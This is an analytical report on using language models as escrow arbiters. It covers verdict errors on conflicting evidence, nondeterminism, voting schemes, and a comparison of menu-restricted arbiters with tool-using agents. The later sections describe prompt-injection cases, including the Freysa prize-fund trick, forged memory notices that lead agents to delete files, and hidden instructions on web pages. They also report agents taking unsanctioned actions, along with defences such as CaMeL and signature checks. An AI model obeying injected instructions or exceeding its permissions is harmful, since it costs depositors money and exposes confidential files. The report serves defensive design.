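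Borderline cases are more common among disputes than among ordinary jobs, because people seldom contest a clear result. Suppose 4% of 10,000 website jobs are borderline. If a quarter of those lead to a dispute, but only 1% of the others do, the arbiter receives 100 borderline cases and 96 clear ones. A test on ordinary jobs would therefore reveal little about the arbiter's decisions in borderline cases, which make up about half of its work.

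### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured how often models pick a side when the evidence points both ways. The models fact-checked 285 public claims against evidence that human annotators had already collected. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The annotators had labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting and 35 as lacking evidence. Xu tested four single models and a panel of three (two Claude 4.5 models and GPT-4o-mini) that decided by majority.

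| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Picked a side when evidence was lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

The judges made these errors even though the prompt encouraged them to answer "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that answer, instructed the judges not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all with the answer "conflicting". Xu turned off or reduced the single models' extended reasoning where possible, so an arbiter that reasons at length might do better.

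One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but indicated a possible risk for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many readers would defend that answer for the general claim, so the case shows how much the error rate depends on the annotators' labels.

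Letting an arbiter search for more evidence could help when evidence is lacking, but not when it already has the evidence for both sides. Choosing an arbiter by its score on one test is also risky. On a second set of claims, for which Xu artificially combined supporting and refuting sentences, the four models picked a side on 24 to 38% of conflicting claims. The model that did so most often in the first test, gpt-oss-120b, did so least often in the second.

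### Recognising a conflict and ruling anyway

A model might pick a side because it misses the conflict, or it might pick one even though it can recognise the conflict. To distinguish these explanations, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that did not mention verdicts. The model had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each.

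GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, because they often missed conflicts they had reported in their own verdicts. It therefore remains unclear whether those two recognise the conflict when they have wrongly picked a side.

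In another experiment, the models listed the evidence for and against each claim before ruling on it. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and in 18 of those its list included evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list included such evidence in 23. Xu mentions one possible explanation but does not test it: many training methods and benchmarks score an admission of uncertainty no better than a wrong answer, so guessing carries little penalty.

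### Remedies and the correct rulings they cost

Xu tried several remedies on the panel and also measured how often it still ruled correctly on 100 clear claims.

| Procedure | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Ruled correctly on clear claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without a "conflicting" option | 88.7% | 95% |
| Majority vote with that option | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
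| Majority vote, average confidence at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Majority vote plus a separate evidence check | 10.0% | 65% |
| Evidence check and confidence threshold together | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the option to decline reduced errors by far the most. The later remedies reduced the remaining errors mainly by withholding more rulings, including correct ones. On 22 of the 100 clear claims, the last procedure withheld a correct ruling that the ordinary majority vote had given. In escrow, the default rule would decide those cases, so if the default were a refund, some sellers who had plainly done good work would not be paid.

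Voting left many errors because the judges often made the same ones. Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's 28 errors. In 14 of these, all three judges picked the same side, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to pick a side. The unanimity rule in *RFC* would have caught those 13 but not the 14 on which all three agreed.

The panel's stated confidence differed little between wrong and right rulings, averaging 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it ruled correctly on clear claims. Arbitova's threshold of 0.85 would have missed 24 of the panel's 28 errors. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped all but two, but on the artificially combined claims it reduced correct rulings on clear claims from 74% to 41%.

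The panel's confidence was reasonably accurate on clear claims, where it differed from the actual success rate by about seven percentage points on average. But a model can be good at judging which side is more likely to be right and still choose a side when it should decline to decide. This is another reason to keep confidence out of the payout calculation, as *RFC* now does.

In the separate evidence check, another model run split each claim into parts and recorded whether the evidence on each part was mixed. If the evidence on any part was mixed, a program blocked one-sided verdicts on the whole claim. The check flagged 13 of the 28 errors but also 21 of the 100 clear claims. One of these was the claim that the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence strongly supported it, but the check found mixed evidence on a minor detail. A similar check on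 the website could withhold payment over an ambiguous caption.

Making a model list the evidence before ruling also had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29.3% to 18.0% (17 fewer errors), but it wrongly called 20% of clear claims conflicting, up from 9% (11 more errors). Listing the evidence helped gpt-oss-120b without this drawback and did not help Mistral Small 4.

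### How far the results apply to escrow

The buyer and the seller in a dispute almost always submit opposing evidence, and the arbiter's job is to weigh it. A model that answered "unresolved" whenever both sides had evidence would almost never decide a case. In escrow, "unresolved" should mean that the evidence is missing or remains evenly balanced after the arbiter has applied the burden of proof. Xu's percentages therefore do not predict how often an arbiter would wrongly pick a side in a payment dispute, but they do show that giving a model the option to decline is not enough to make it decline when it should.

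The labels are uncertain too. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial in which two people labelled 20 claims under the same written rules. They agreed on ten. One thought three claims should stay marked as conflicting and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims. Xu therefore treats the results as disagreement with the dataset's labels, not as a confirmed error rate.

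Randomness does not seem to explain why models answer when they should decline. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about preferences, including some that the given information left undetermined, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. On one difficult subset, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 0% at a temperature of 1 and 3% at zero. Lowering the temperature also made the models no better at recognising impossible cases. Making an arbiter's answers more repeatable may therefore not make it decline when it should.

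### Why a repeated run can change the ruling

A model may rule differently on the same case even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same ruling every time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found this inconsistency in early 2025 when they put 500 questions from real two-party court cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

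A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides and orders its sums. A buyer who reruns the arbiter at a busier hour can therefore get slightly different token probabilities. The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

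Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased processing time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models.

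Later work helps explain why choices are most likely to change in close cases. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a very small model when inputs were processed alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. More precise arithmetic prevented every change but required about twice the memory and computation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and types of hardware and similarly found significant numerical variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none near 0 or 1.

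This fits one developer's report in the *RFC* discussion that 4% of verdicts changed, mostly in borderline cases, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. Nobody has verified that report. Another contributor, who runs a review service, reported that in borderline cases the approve-or-reject verdict was much more stable than the confidence or the number of problems found.

An operator who tests repeatability on only a few files may miss the problem, because the effect of batching can vary with input length. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two leading scores at more than half of the steps.

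Changing the company that hosts the model can change more verdicts than rerunning it. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt, cases and temperature setting. The verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims (77.8%). The test covered one model on two services, but it suggests that a procedure manifest should name the host as well as the model.

### Combining several runs

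Suppose a borderline website gets "release" in 60% of independent runs and "refund" in the other 40%. An arbiter that runs once will order a refund 40% of the time. If it takes the majority of five runs, the chance of a refund is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 32%.

If all five runs must agree, the case ends as "unresolved" with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ ≈ 91%.

The next table also includes an intermediate rule that accepts a ruling if no more than one run differs.

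| Chance of "release" in one run | Majority says "refund" | Unresolved if one run may differ | Unresolved if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 58% | 91% |
| 80% | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% |

Majority voting works well when the model is already consistent, but it hides how close a borderline case was. Requiring unanimity reveals that doubt, but it sends 23% of cases to the default rule even when the model favours one side in 95% of runs. The intermediate rule reduces that to about 2% and still leaves unresolved most cases in which the model favours one side in 60% of runs.

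More runs make a majority more stable, but slowly. In the 60% case, the chance of a refund is still about 25% with 11 runs and 7% with 51. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern by asking two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, a majority of 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. For the least stable tasks, even 50 runs were not enough.

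Those figures come from runs at the ordinary temperature of 1, where an average of about 14% of runs differed from the majority. At temperature zero, the averages were 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, although the runs on one task still split evenly. Variation also depends on the texts being judged. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a judge given pairs of identical texts contradicted itself on 0.44% of pairs written by one model and 3.61% of pairs written by another. An operator therefore needs to measure variation on actual disputes.

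Repeating a run cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model misreads the brand guide and answers "release" 99% of the time, five runs will all return "release" in about 95% of trials. Majority voting brings the result closer to the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right. If human arbitrators would agree that the evidence does not settle the dispute, a majority of 51 runs only makes the unsupported ruling easier to reproduce. Similarly, in the Polymarket study, the more repeatable models did not always match the human decision more often.

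Five runs at temperature zero may also provide less information than five independent runs. If the server processes them under the same conditions, it may repeat one calculation, and with Thinking Machines Lab's software it always will. This creates a conflict within the *RFC* proposal. A fully reproducible judge prevents an operator from choosing among different results, but because its runs never differ at temperature zero, the rule that turns disagreement between runs into "unresolved" has no effect.

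The parties could avoid this by setting the temperature above zero and fixing the random numbers for each run in advance. A program could derive those numbers from the run's identifier once neither party can alter any part of that identifier. The five runs could then differ, but anyone repeating one of them with the same model and software would get the same answer.

### What the menu does to the answer

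Rewording the options can change rulings more than most of Xu's other remedies. When Xu reduced the prompt to the four labels and a short explanation of each, all four single models picked a side on about 59 to 64% of conflicting claims. With a proper definition of "conflicting" and an instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refutes", the two proprietary models did about as well as with the full prompt. The two open models also needed the examples. An escrow agreement should therefore explain when "unresolved" applies, rather than only list it beside "release" and "refund".

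Asking which side should win may also encourage an arbiter to pick a winner when the two sides are about equally strong. The models Yagubyan tested could declare a tie, but they often named a winner even when their separate scores for the two answers were nearly equal. The average difference was only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. In the website dispute, judging each requirement separately would give the arbiter less reason to look for an overall winner.

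The order of the options may also affect which one a model chooses. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers labelled first, so it may have preferred its own work. The evidence for an order effect is therefore weak, and the test compared competing answers rather than entries on a payout menu.

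Changing the order of the options between runs is a simple precaution. Suppose a model picks the first option whenever a case is close. If "release" always comes first, all five runs will return "release". If the order varies, the runs will split, and a rule against disagreement can return "unresolved". The parties have to fix the sequence of orders in advance so that the operator cannot choose a favourable one. They can vary the numbers assigned to the options in the same way, as long as a program translates them back before anything reaches the contract.

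A strict output format can also interfere with a model's reasoning, because models often work through a problem in writing and a format that allows only one digit leaves no room for this. Xu's prompt asked for one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. The probability Xu then measured for gpt-oss-120b's chosen verdict was never below 0.99998. On the 57 conflicting claims where the model picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. The model had effectively decided while writing its reasons, before it gave the verdict.

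An operator therefore cannot use the probability of the final token to identify close cases. Xu also asked for a single letter, but the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, not the other verdicts. Masking those alternatives would produce a valid menu entry, but the resulting percentages would not measure doubt about the case.

Xu does not compare verdict accuracy with and without written reasoning, so these results do not show how much harm a one-digit format would do. *RFC* reduces the risk by letting the model write out its reasoning before the verdict line, provided the output limit is high enough for it to reach that line. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a study of scoring scales, allowed most judges 1,024 tokens but raised the limit to between 8,192 and 16,384 for reasoning models to avoid cutting them off. Under *RFC*, a run that stopped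 early would count as unresolved, and the default rule might decide a clear case only because the limit was too low.

### Disputes that arbitrators could not decide

A direct test would use closed escrow disputes, with the parties' consent. Three experienced arbitrators would read each file separately, without seeing the original ruling, and apply the contract's burden of proof and its definition of "unresolved". Researchers would keep the disputes in which all three found that the evidence supported no finding or all three chose the same payout. Disputes on which the arbitrators disagreed would form a separate group, because people may differ on whether a case can be decided.

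The arbiter would then decide every case under its full procedure. Researchers would count how often it picked a side in the undecidable disputes and how often it answered "unresolved" in the clear ones. They need both figures because a model that always declined would score perfectly on the first. They would also repeat the test on different days and through a second hosting service to see how many rulings changed on the same evidence.

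Finding enough undecidable cases would be expensive. If the arbitrators agreed that 10% of disputes were undecidable, a sample of 200 such cases would require 2,000 files and 6,000 separate readings, which would cost $300,000 at $50 for each ten-minute reading. With 200 cases, an observed error rate of 20% would suggest a true rate of roughly 15 to 26%. Researchers could save money by sending the arbitrators only the cases on which the model's runs disagreed, but they would then miss cases in which every run picked the same side without enough evidence.

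## How errors compare with those of agents that have unrestricted tools

An arbiter that misjudges weak evidence can still only choose from its menu, while a tool-using agent can act on the same misjudgment in ways that nobody listed beforehand. The agent can also avoid some mistakes by asking for more information when an arbiter would have to rule on the existing file. The case for restricting an arbiter depends on how these two effects compare.

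### Three faults in two systems

Suppose two operators each handle the $2,000 website dispute. One runs an arbiter that reads a closed record and sends the escrow contract one of four numbers, which stand for release, refund, split and unresolved. The other runs an agent with a browser, an email account and a wallet holding the deposits for 25 such disputes, $50,000 in all. The agent pays out what it considers fair.

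Both models might misread a requirement, for example by overlooking that the brand guide permits the second typeface in captions. The arbiter then orders a refund, and the seller wrongly loses $2,000. The agent also refunds the buyer, but it might then spend $600 of other people's deposits on another designer to correct typefaces that were never wrong. Only the wallet's balance limits how much the agent can spend this way.

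If the seller's page contains a hidden instruction, the worst the arbiter can do is choose "release", which lets a seller who failed to deliver keep $2,000. An agent with unrestricted tools could send all $50,000 to a stranger and email them the buyer's confidential files. The operator could replace the money but could not make the files confidential again.

The connection might drop just after either system orders a refund, so that no confirmation arrives. The menu-restricted arbiter's software sends the ruling again. The contract rejects the second message if the first already closed the dispute, and otherwise pays the buyer, so the worst result is a delay. The unrestricted agent's wallet keeps no record of which disputes are closed. If the first transfer went through and the agent creates a new one, the buyer receives another $2,000 from someone else's deposit. If the agent reconsiders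 the case before retrying, it might also pay the seller. With no limit on retries, it could keep making transfers until the wallet is empty.

Much of this difference comes from the shared wallet. With a separate wallet for each dispute, the agent could pay out no more than $2,000 in any of the three situations. But the money could still go to a stranger, and the files could still leak.

### What an agent can do that a menu cannot

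Supporters of agents can argue that many disputes require solving a problem rather than choosing between payouts. For example, if neither party submitted the brand guide, an agent can email the buyer and get it within minutes.

An agent with unrestricted tools can also arrange a repair. For example, it might ask the seller to correct three pages by Friday, get the buyer's consent, and pay the seller when the work is done.

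Fraud may be the best example of a case that a fixed menu handles badly. Suppose the agent notices that the same buyer has disputed eleven websites this year under four company names, each time with the same complaint. The sensible response is to hold the money and alert someone, but an agent limited to a menu of payouts can't do that.

None of these tasks requires a wallet, however. To ask for a file, an arbiter needs a way to message both parties, so that each can see and challenge the other's answer. A redelivery entry on the menu would allow the repair, and another entry could freeze the deposit and refer suspected fraud to a person. An operator can add these once someone has thought of them, so the agent's remaining advantage lies in situations that nobody foresaw. Operators could estimate how common those are by letting arbiters record when they chose "unresolved" because no entry fitted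 the case.

### Agents that handle refunds and bank accounts

Customer-service tests give some idea of how reliably agents apply a company's rules. In τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer, and an agent handles requests for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this test to five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. The five models scored between 85.6% and 91.4%.

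The researchers then had the customer add a plausible but wrong suggestion, for example that an upgrade to business class would solve the problem. Scores fell to between 53.8% and 79.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 percentage points, GPT 5.5 about 20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 32. The simulated customers had instructions to back down if the agent objected, so the agents failed under little pressure. Scores fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution, and a warning in the agent's instructions only partly helped.

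Parties to a dispute routinely make self-serving suggestions, so an escrow agent would face this problem in most cases. But the other party could point out what was wrong with a suggestion, an advantage the agents in the test didn't have.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the rules themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes *τ-Banking*, a related test that spreads a bank's policies and products over 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that leading models' published scores are about 25% on a single attempt. Even when the prompt included the necessary documents, the best model reached only about 40%. Searching therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty, and an escrow operator who gave an agent the complete agreement could not assume that it would follow every clause.

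An agent can also break the rules and still reach the correct result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined how GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 reached their results in the airline and retail tests, which include refund requests. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) states that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes in that study involved a procedural violation. An escrow agent might similarly refund the right buyer without giving the seller a chance to respond. An escrow contract can prevent that particular violation by rejecting any ruling until the seller's deadline to respond has passed.

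Some recorded failures may result from flaws in the tests. Sierra, which publishes these benchmarks, has released corrections to its existing domains to make scoring more accurate.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested how agents handle lost confirmations in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They simulated two office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice, and injected faults such as a timeout after the server had already received the request. An agent that retried immediately duplicated an action in 20 to 76% of runs, depending on the task and how often faults occurred. When software checked whether the action had succeeded before retrying, duplicates occurred in 0 to 20% of runs.

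The comparison favours the safer method because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking. They also used one small model and only 25 runs per setting. In a separate test, checking and never retrying produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, while checking and then retrying produced them in about 28%. A check can fail when it reads a record that the system hasn't updated yet.

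An idempotency key, which is an identifier attached to a request, gives stronger protection because the server ignores any repeat of a request it has already handled with that key. The dispute number serves the same purpose in an escrow contract that accepts only one ruling per dispute. An operator who wants to let an agent make payments can ask the payment company to enforce such a key, so that the agent doesn't have to remember what it has paid.

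Sharma tests a harder situation, in which checking gives no answer because the outcome doesn't exist yet. Each of 321 simulated orders has a pending customer payment. The merchant's payment processor, accounts, order system and bank feed receive late, duplicated or missing messages, so they disagree. The agent can read them, wait, charge the customer again, or take a final step such as shipping the goods or giving a refund. It can also query the true status of the payment, but the answer is "unknown" until the payment succeeds or fails.

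Ninety of the orders form pairs. The two orders in each pair look identical when the agent takes over but turn out differently, so they reveal programs that act on a guess. One program shipped at the first sign of payment and was exactly right in 65.7% of runs, second only to a cautious program described below. But on the pairs it had the highest average loss of any program, $253.53 per order, because it also shipped goods to customers whose payments then failed.

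The cautious program took no irreversible step until the status query confirmed the outcome. It was exactly right in 85.4% of runs, with an average loss of $31.37 across all orders. It failed whenever the outcome came after the shipping deadline, because waiting for confirmation then meant losing the sale.

Sharma also ran three Google models on a smaller set of 86 runs:

| System | Exactly right | Average loss |
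|---|---|---|
| Cautious program | 93.0% | $6.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.0% | $13.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.2% | $13.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.0% | $82.83 |

The models used the status query in almost every run, although their instructions did not tell them to prefer it. A capable agent can evidently work out a cautious procedure on its own, but the fixed rule still lost less than half as much money as the better models. The model test covers one company's models and one prompt, and two other models hit usage limits before finishing. The paper also contradicts itself in its limitations section, where a passage apparently left over from an earlier version states that nothing in the paper is evidence about any language model.

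### Losses from agents' wallets

Agents have lost money, though individual incidents don't show how often agents make errors. In November 2024, players of a public game called Freysa paid to send messages to an agent whose instructions forbade it to release a prize fund. The agent could approve or reject a transfer, which was in effect a menu of two actions. After 481 failed messages, one player claimed that the "approve" function was for receiving money, and the agent used it to send the player about $47,000. The menu did not prevent this error, though the loss could not exceed the fund.

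In March 2025, someone took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies. The agent's maintainer said the intruder had broken into its control panel, not manipulated the model. Better judgement by the model would not have prevented this, but a contract that limited payments from the wallet could have reduced the loss.

Agents may also exceed their permission when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of 122 runs. The runs were cyber tests with safeguards switched off and did not involve disputes.

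### Checking permission outside the model

Freysa's developers relied on the model to rank their instructions above a player's message. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how dependable such rankings are. The figures here come from the corrected version of October 2026, which replaced the interpretation of the main results given in the original August version.

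In Leong's tests, an agent managed files and could delete them all. Its memory contained a genuine note to preserve the files and a forged notice, with a claim of high authority, ordering their deletion. With one fixed wording, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini never called it, but GPT-5.1 still did in 36% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%.

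The average failure rate was much lower across 50 varied prompts and 29 model services, but it depended on the definition of failure: 1.21% under the scoring rule that Leong had set in advance, and 20.2% if every deletion call counted. Anthropic's models resisted most of the attacks. GPT-5.5 never obeyed notices full of words such as "override", but obeyed calmly worded ones 81 to 100% of the time. An escrow operator who tests an agent only with obvious attacks could therefore see no failures, even if the agent would obey calmly worded ones.

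Leong then had separate software decide what was permitted. One program checked a cryptographic signature on each memory record before the model saw it, and rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. Another checked every deletion against a list of permitted folders. It blocked all 83 attempts to delete files elsewhere, including 34 that used a link inside a permitted folder to reach files outside it. A check of only the written file path would have allowed those 34.

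When a properly signed record contained a harmful instruction to delete files in a permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The software could not detect that the owner didn't want the files deleted. An escrow contract likewise cannot detect whether a hidden line produced a permitted ruling.

These checks follow fixed rules, so the experiment shows that the software worked as designed, but not how well it would resist a determined attacker. Nobody has independently repeated the study, and Leong did not release the data with it.

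### Letting a program control the agent's steps

Some designs keep an agent's tools but control how information reaches them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. In the website dispute, it would operate as follows:

1. One model sees only the operator's request to settle the dispute. It writes a short program that fetches the site, checks the five requirements, adds up the score and pays the buyer or the seller.
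2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the website and returns an answer for each requirement.
3. Other software runs the program and tracks where every value came from. Before a payment, it applies a rule such as "the recipient's account must come from the contract".

A hidden line on the website can't add a payment to a stranger, because the model that wrote the program never reads the site. But the line can still change "not met" to "met", as it can with the map-reduce pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

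Restriction reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had a model write the whole plan, with alternative branches, before it saw any untrusted content. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter the screen's contents so that the agent took a permitted but unintended branch, much as a party can steer an arbiter toward a listed payout.

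### Sending only risky actions for approval

An operator could instead let the agent act freely until a step looks dangerous. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose estimating the probability p that a step is wrong and the harm c, from 0 to 1, if it is. The system then chooses the form of checking with the lowest cost:

γpc + λk + μq

Here γ is the share of errors that the check leaves in place, k is the computation it requires and q is the burden on people. The weights λ and μ set how much k and q count. Suppose a payout has a 20% chance of being wrong and c = 1. Acting directly has an expected loss of 0.20, while human approval has a loss of about 0.06 with the researchers' basic settings, so the system asks a person. For a web search with the same chance of error but c = 0.05, the expected loss from acting directly is only 0.01, so the system runs the search.

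In a simulation of 20-step tasks, this method allowed a seriously harmful error in 7.0% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for a method that used the same computing power but considered only uncertainty. Ranking steps by p × c alone lowered the rate to 5.8% but sent 45% more steps to people. A limit on the total risk per task made the results worse, because once a task reached the limit, the system spent effort checking later, low-risk steps.

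Zhang and colleagues assumed the effect of each check instead of measuring it. In their simulation, human approval removes 96% of errors. The doctors who received faulty advice from ChatGPT corrected a far smaller share, so an operator should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch before relying on human approval.

### Fixed rules and a model together

Another design uses fixed rules for exact questions and a model for the rest. *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, by Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, describes such a system and was presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The system checks whether a proposed cryptocurrency transaction matches what the user asked for in ordinary language, rather than settling disputes. If a user wants at least 0.50 units of a token and the transaction guarantees only 0.48, the system should reject it.

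Rules compare tokens, amounts and addresses, and GPT-4o judges questions of meaning. Failure of any critical check leads to rejection, whatever the other checks find. The researchers compared the combination with each part alone on transactions from three services:

| Service | Rules and GPT-4o | Rules alone | GPT-4o with one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 97.38% | 44.13% | 64.27% |
| CoW Protocol | 96.20% | 83.15% | 61.45% |
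| Uniswap | 99.85% | 66.08% | 69.15% |

Three-quarters of the 18,000 transactions in the full collection were faulty, so a program that rejected everything would have been right 75% of the time. GPT-4o alone did worse than that on every service. Splitting its task into five successive prompts did not reliably help, because an early mistake about a number or address affected the later steps.

The test favors the combined system, because the system's developers built it and made most faulty transactions by changing a single detail, which rules can often catch. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably do better alone. Dividing the work still makes sense for the website, where typed fields would serve the same purpose. A program would measure what it can, and the model would judge only whether the design suits the brand.

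### What each restriction leaves open

The table assumes that the escrow contract enforces the menu and that the agent controls a shared wallet.

| Failure | Restriction that limits it | What remains | What an unrestricted agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement | Escrow balance | Up to $2,000 goes to the wrong party | Spending on needless repairs, but also a chance to ask first |
| Hidden instruction | Action menu | The wrong listed payout | Payments to strangers and leaked files |
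| Planted web page | Closed evidence record | False documents from the parties | Exposure to every page the agent opens |
| Repeated payment call | One ruling per dispute | Delay | Duplicate payments from other deposits |
| Flaw shared by many cases | Payment limit per period | Losses up to the limit until someone notices | Loss of everything in the wallet |
| Weak evidence | "Unresolved" entry and default rule | A model may still pick a side | Further inquiry, or a payment on a guess |
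| Stolen key | Payouts only to the two parties | False rulings in open disputes | Theft of the whole balance |
| Problem that no entry covers | None, because the menu causes it | An unfair payout or an unhelpful default | A possible remedy, with its own errors |

### A trial on the same disputes

None of the experiments above gives the same payment disputes to an arbiter with a fixed menu and to an unrestricted agent. They therefore cannot show which of the two makes the costlier errors. A trial could use one model in four systems, with test money:

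- an arbiter with the four menu entries and a closed record;
- the same arbiter with permission to question both parties, and with entries for redelivery and referral to a person;
- an agent with a browser, email and a separate $2,000 wallet for each dispute;
- the same agent with a shared $50,000 wallet.

The disputes would include ordinary cases and cases involving missing files, repairable defects, repeat fraud, hidden instructions or lost payment confirmations. Researchers would pay participants according to the outcome, to give them a reason to argue and cheat. The researchers would record all money sent to the wrong person, including other people's deposits, as well as leaked documents and the time to a decision. Independent experts who did not know which system had handled a case would judge whether the result was fair.

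Average accuracy would not be enough to choose between the systems, because a rare error can lose far more money than a common one. Suppose the arbiter sends the full $2,000 to the wrong party in 10% of disputes and the agent does so in only 5%, because it asks better questions. The agent then saves an average of $100 per dispute. If it also empties a shared wallet of $50,000 once in 500 disputes, that costs an average of $100 per dispute and cancels the saving.

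Researchers would need about 1,500 disputes without such a loss to rule out a rate of one in 500 with 95% confidence. Repeating the same few cases would not be enough. In one part of his study, Leong collected 41,455 model responses but warned that they came from only 44 different prompts, so they provided little evidence about attacks with other wording. The separate $2,000 wallets would make rare failures much less expensive and the trial easier to interpret. If the agent kept its lower error rate under that limit, an operator could reasonably prefer it for disputes without confidential files. If the arbiter that can ask questions did equally well, the operator would gain nothing by giving the model a wallet.
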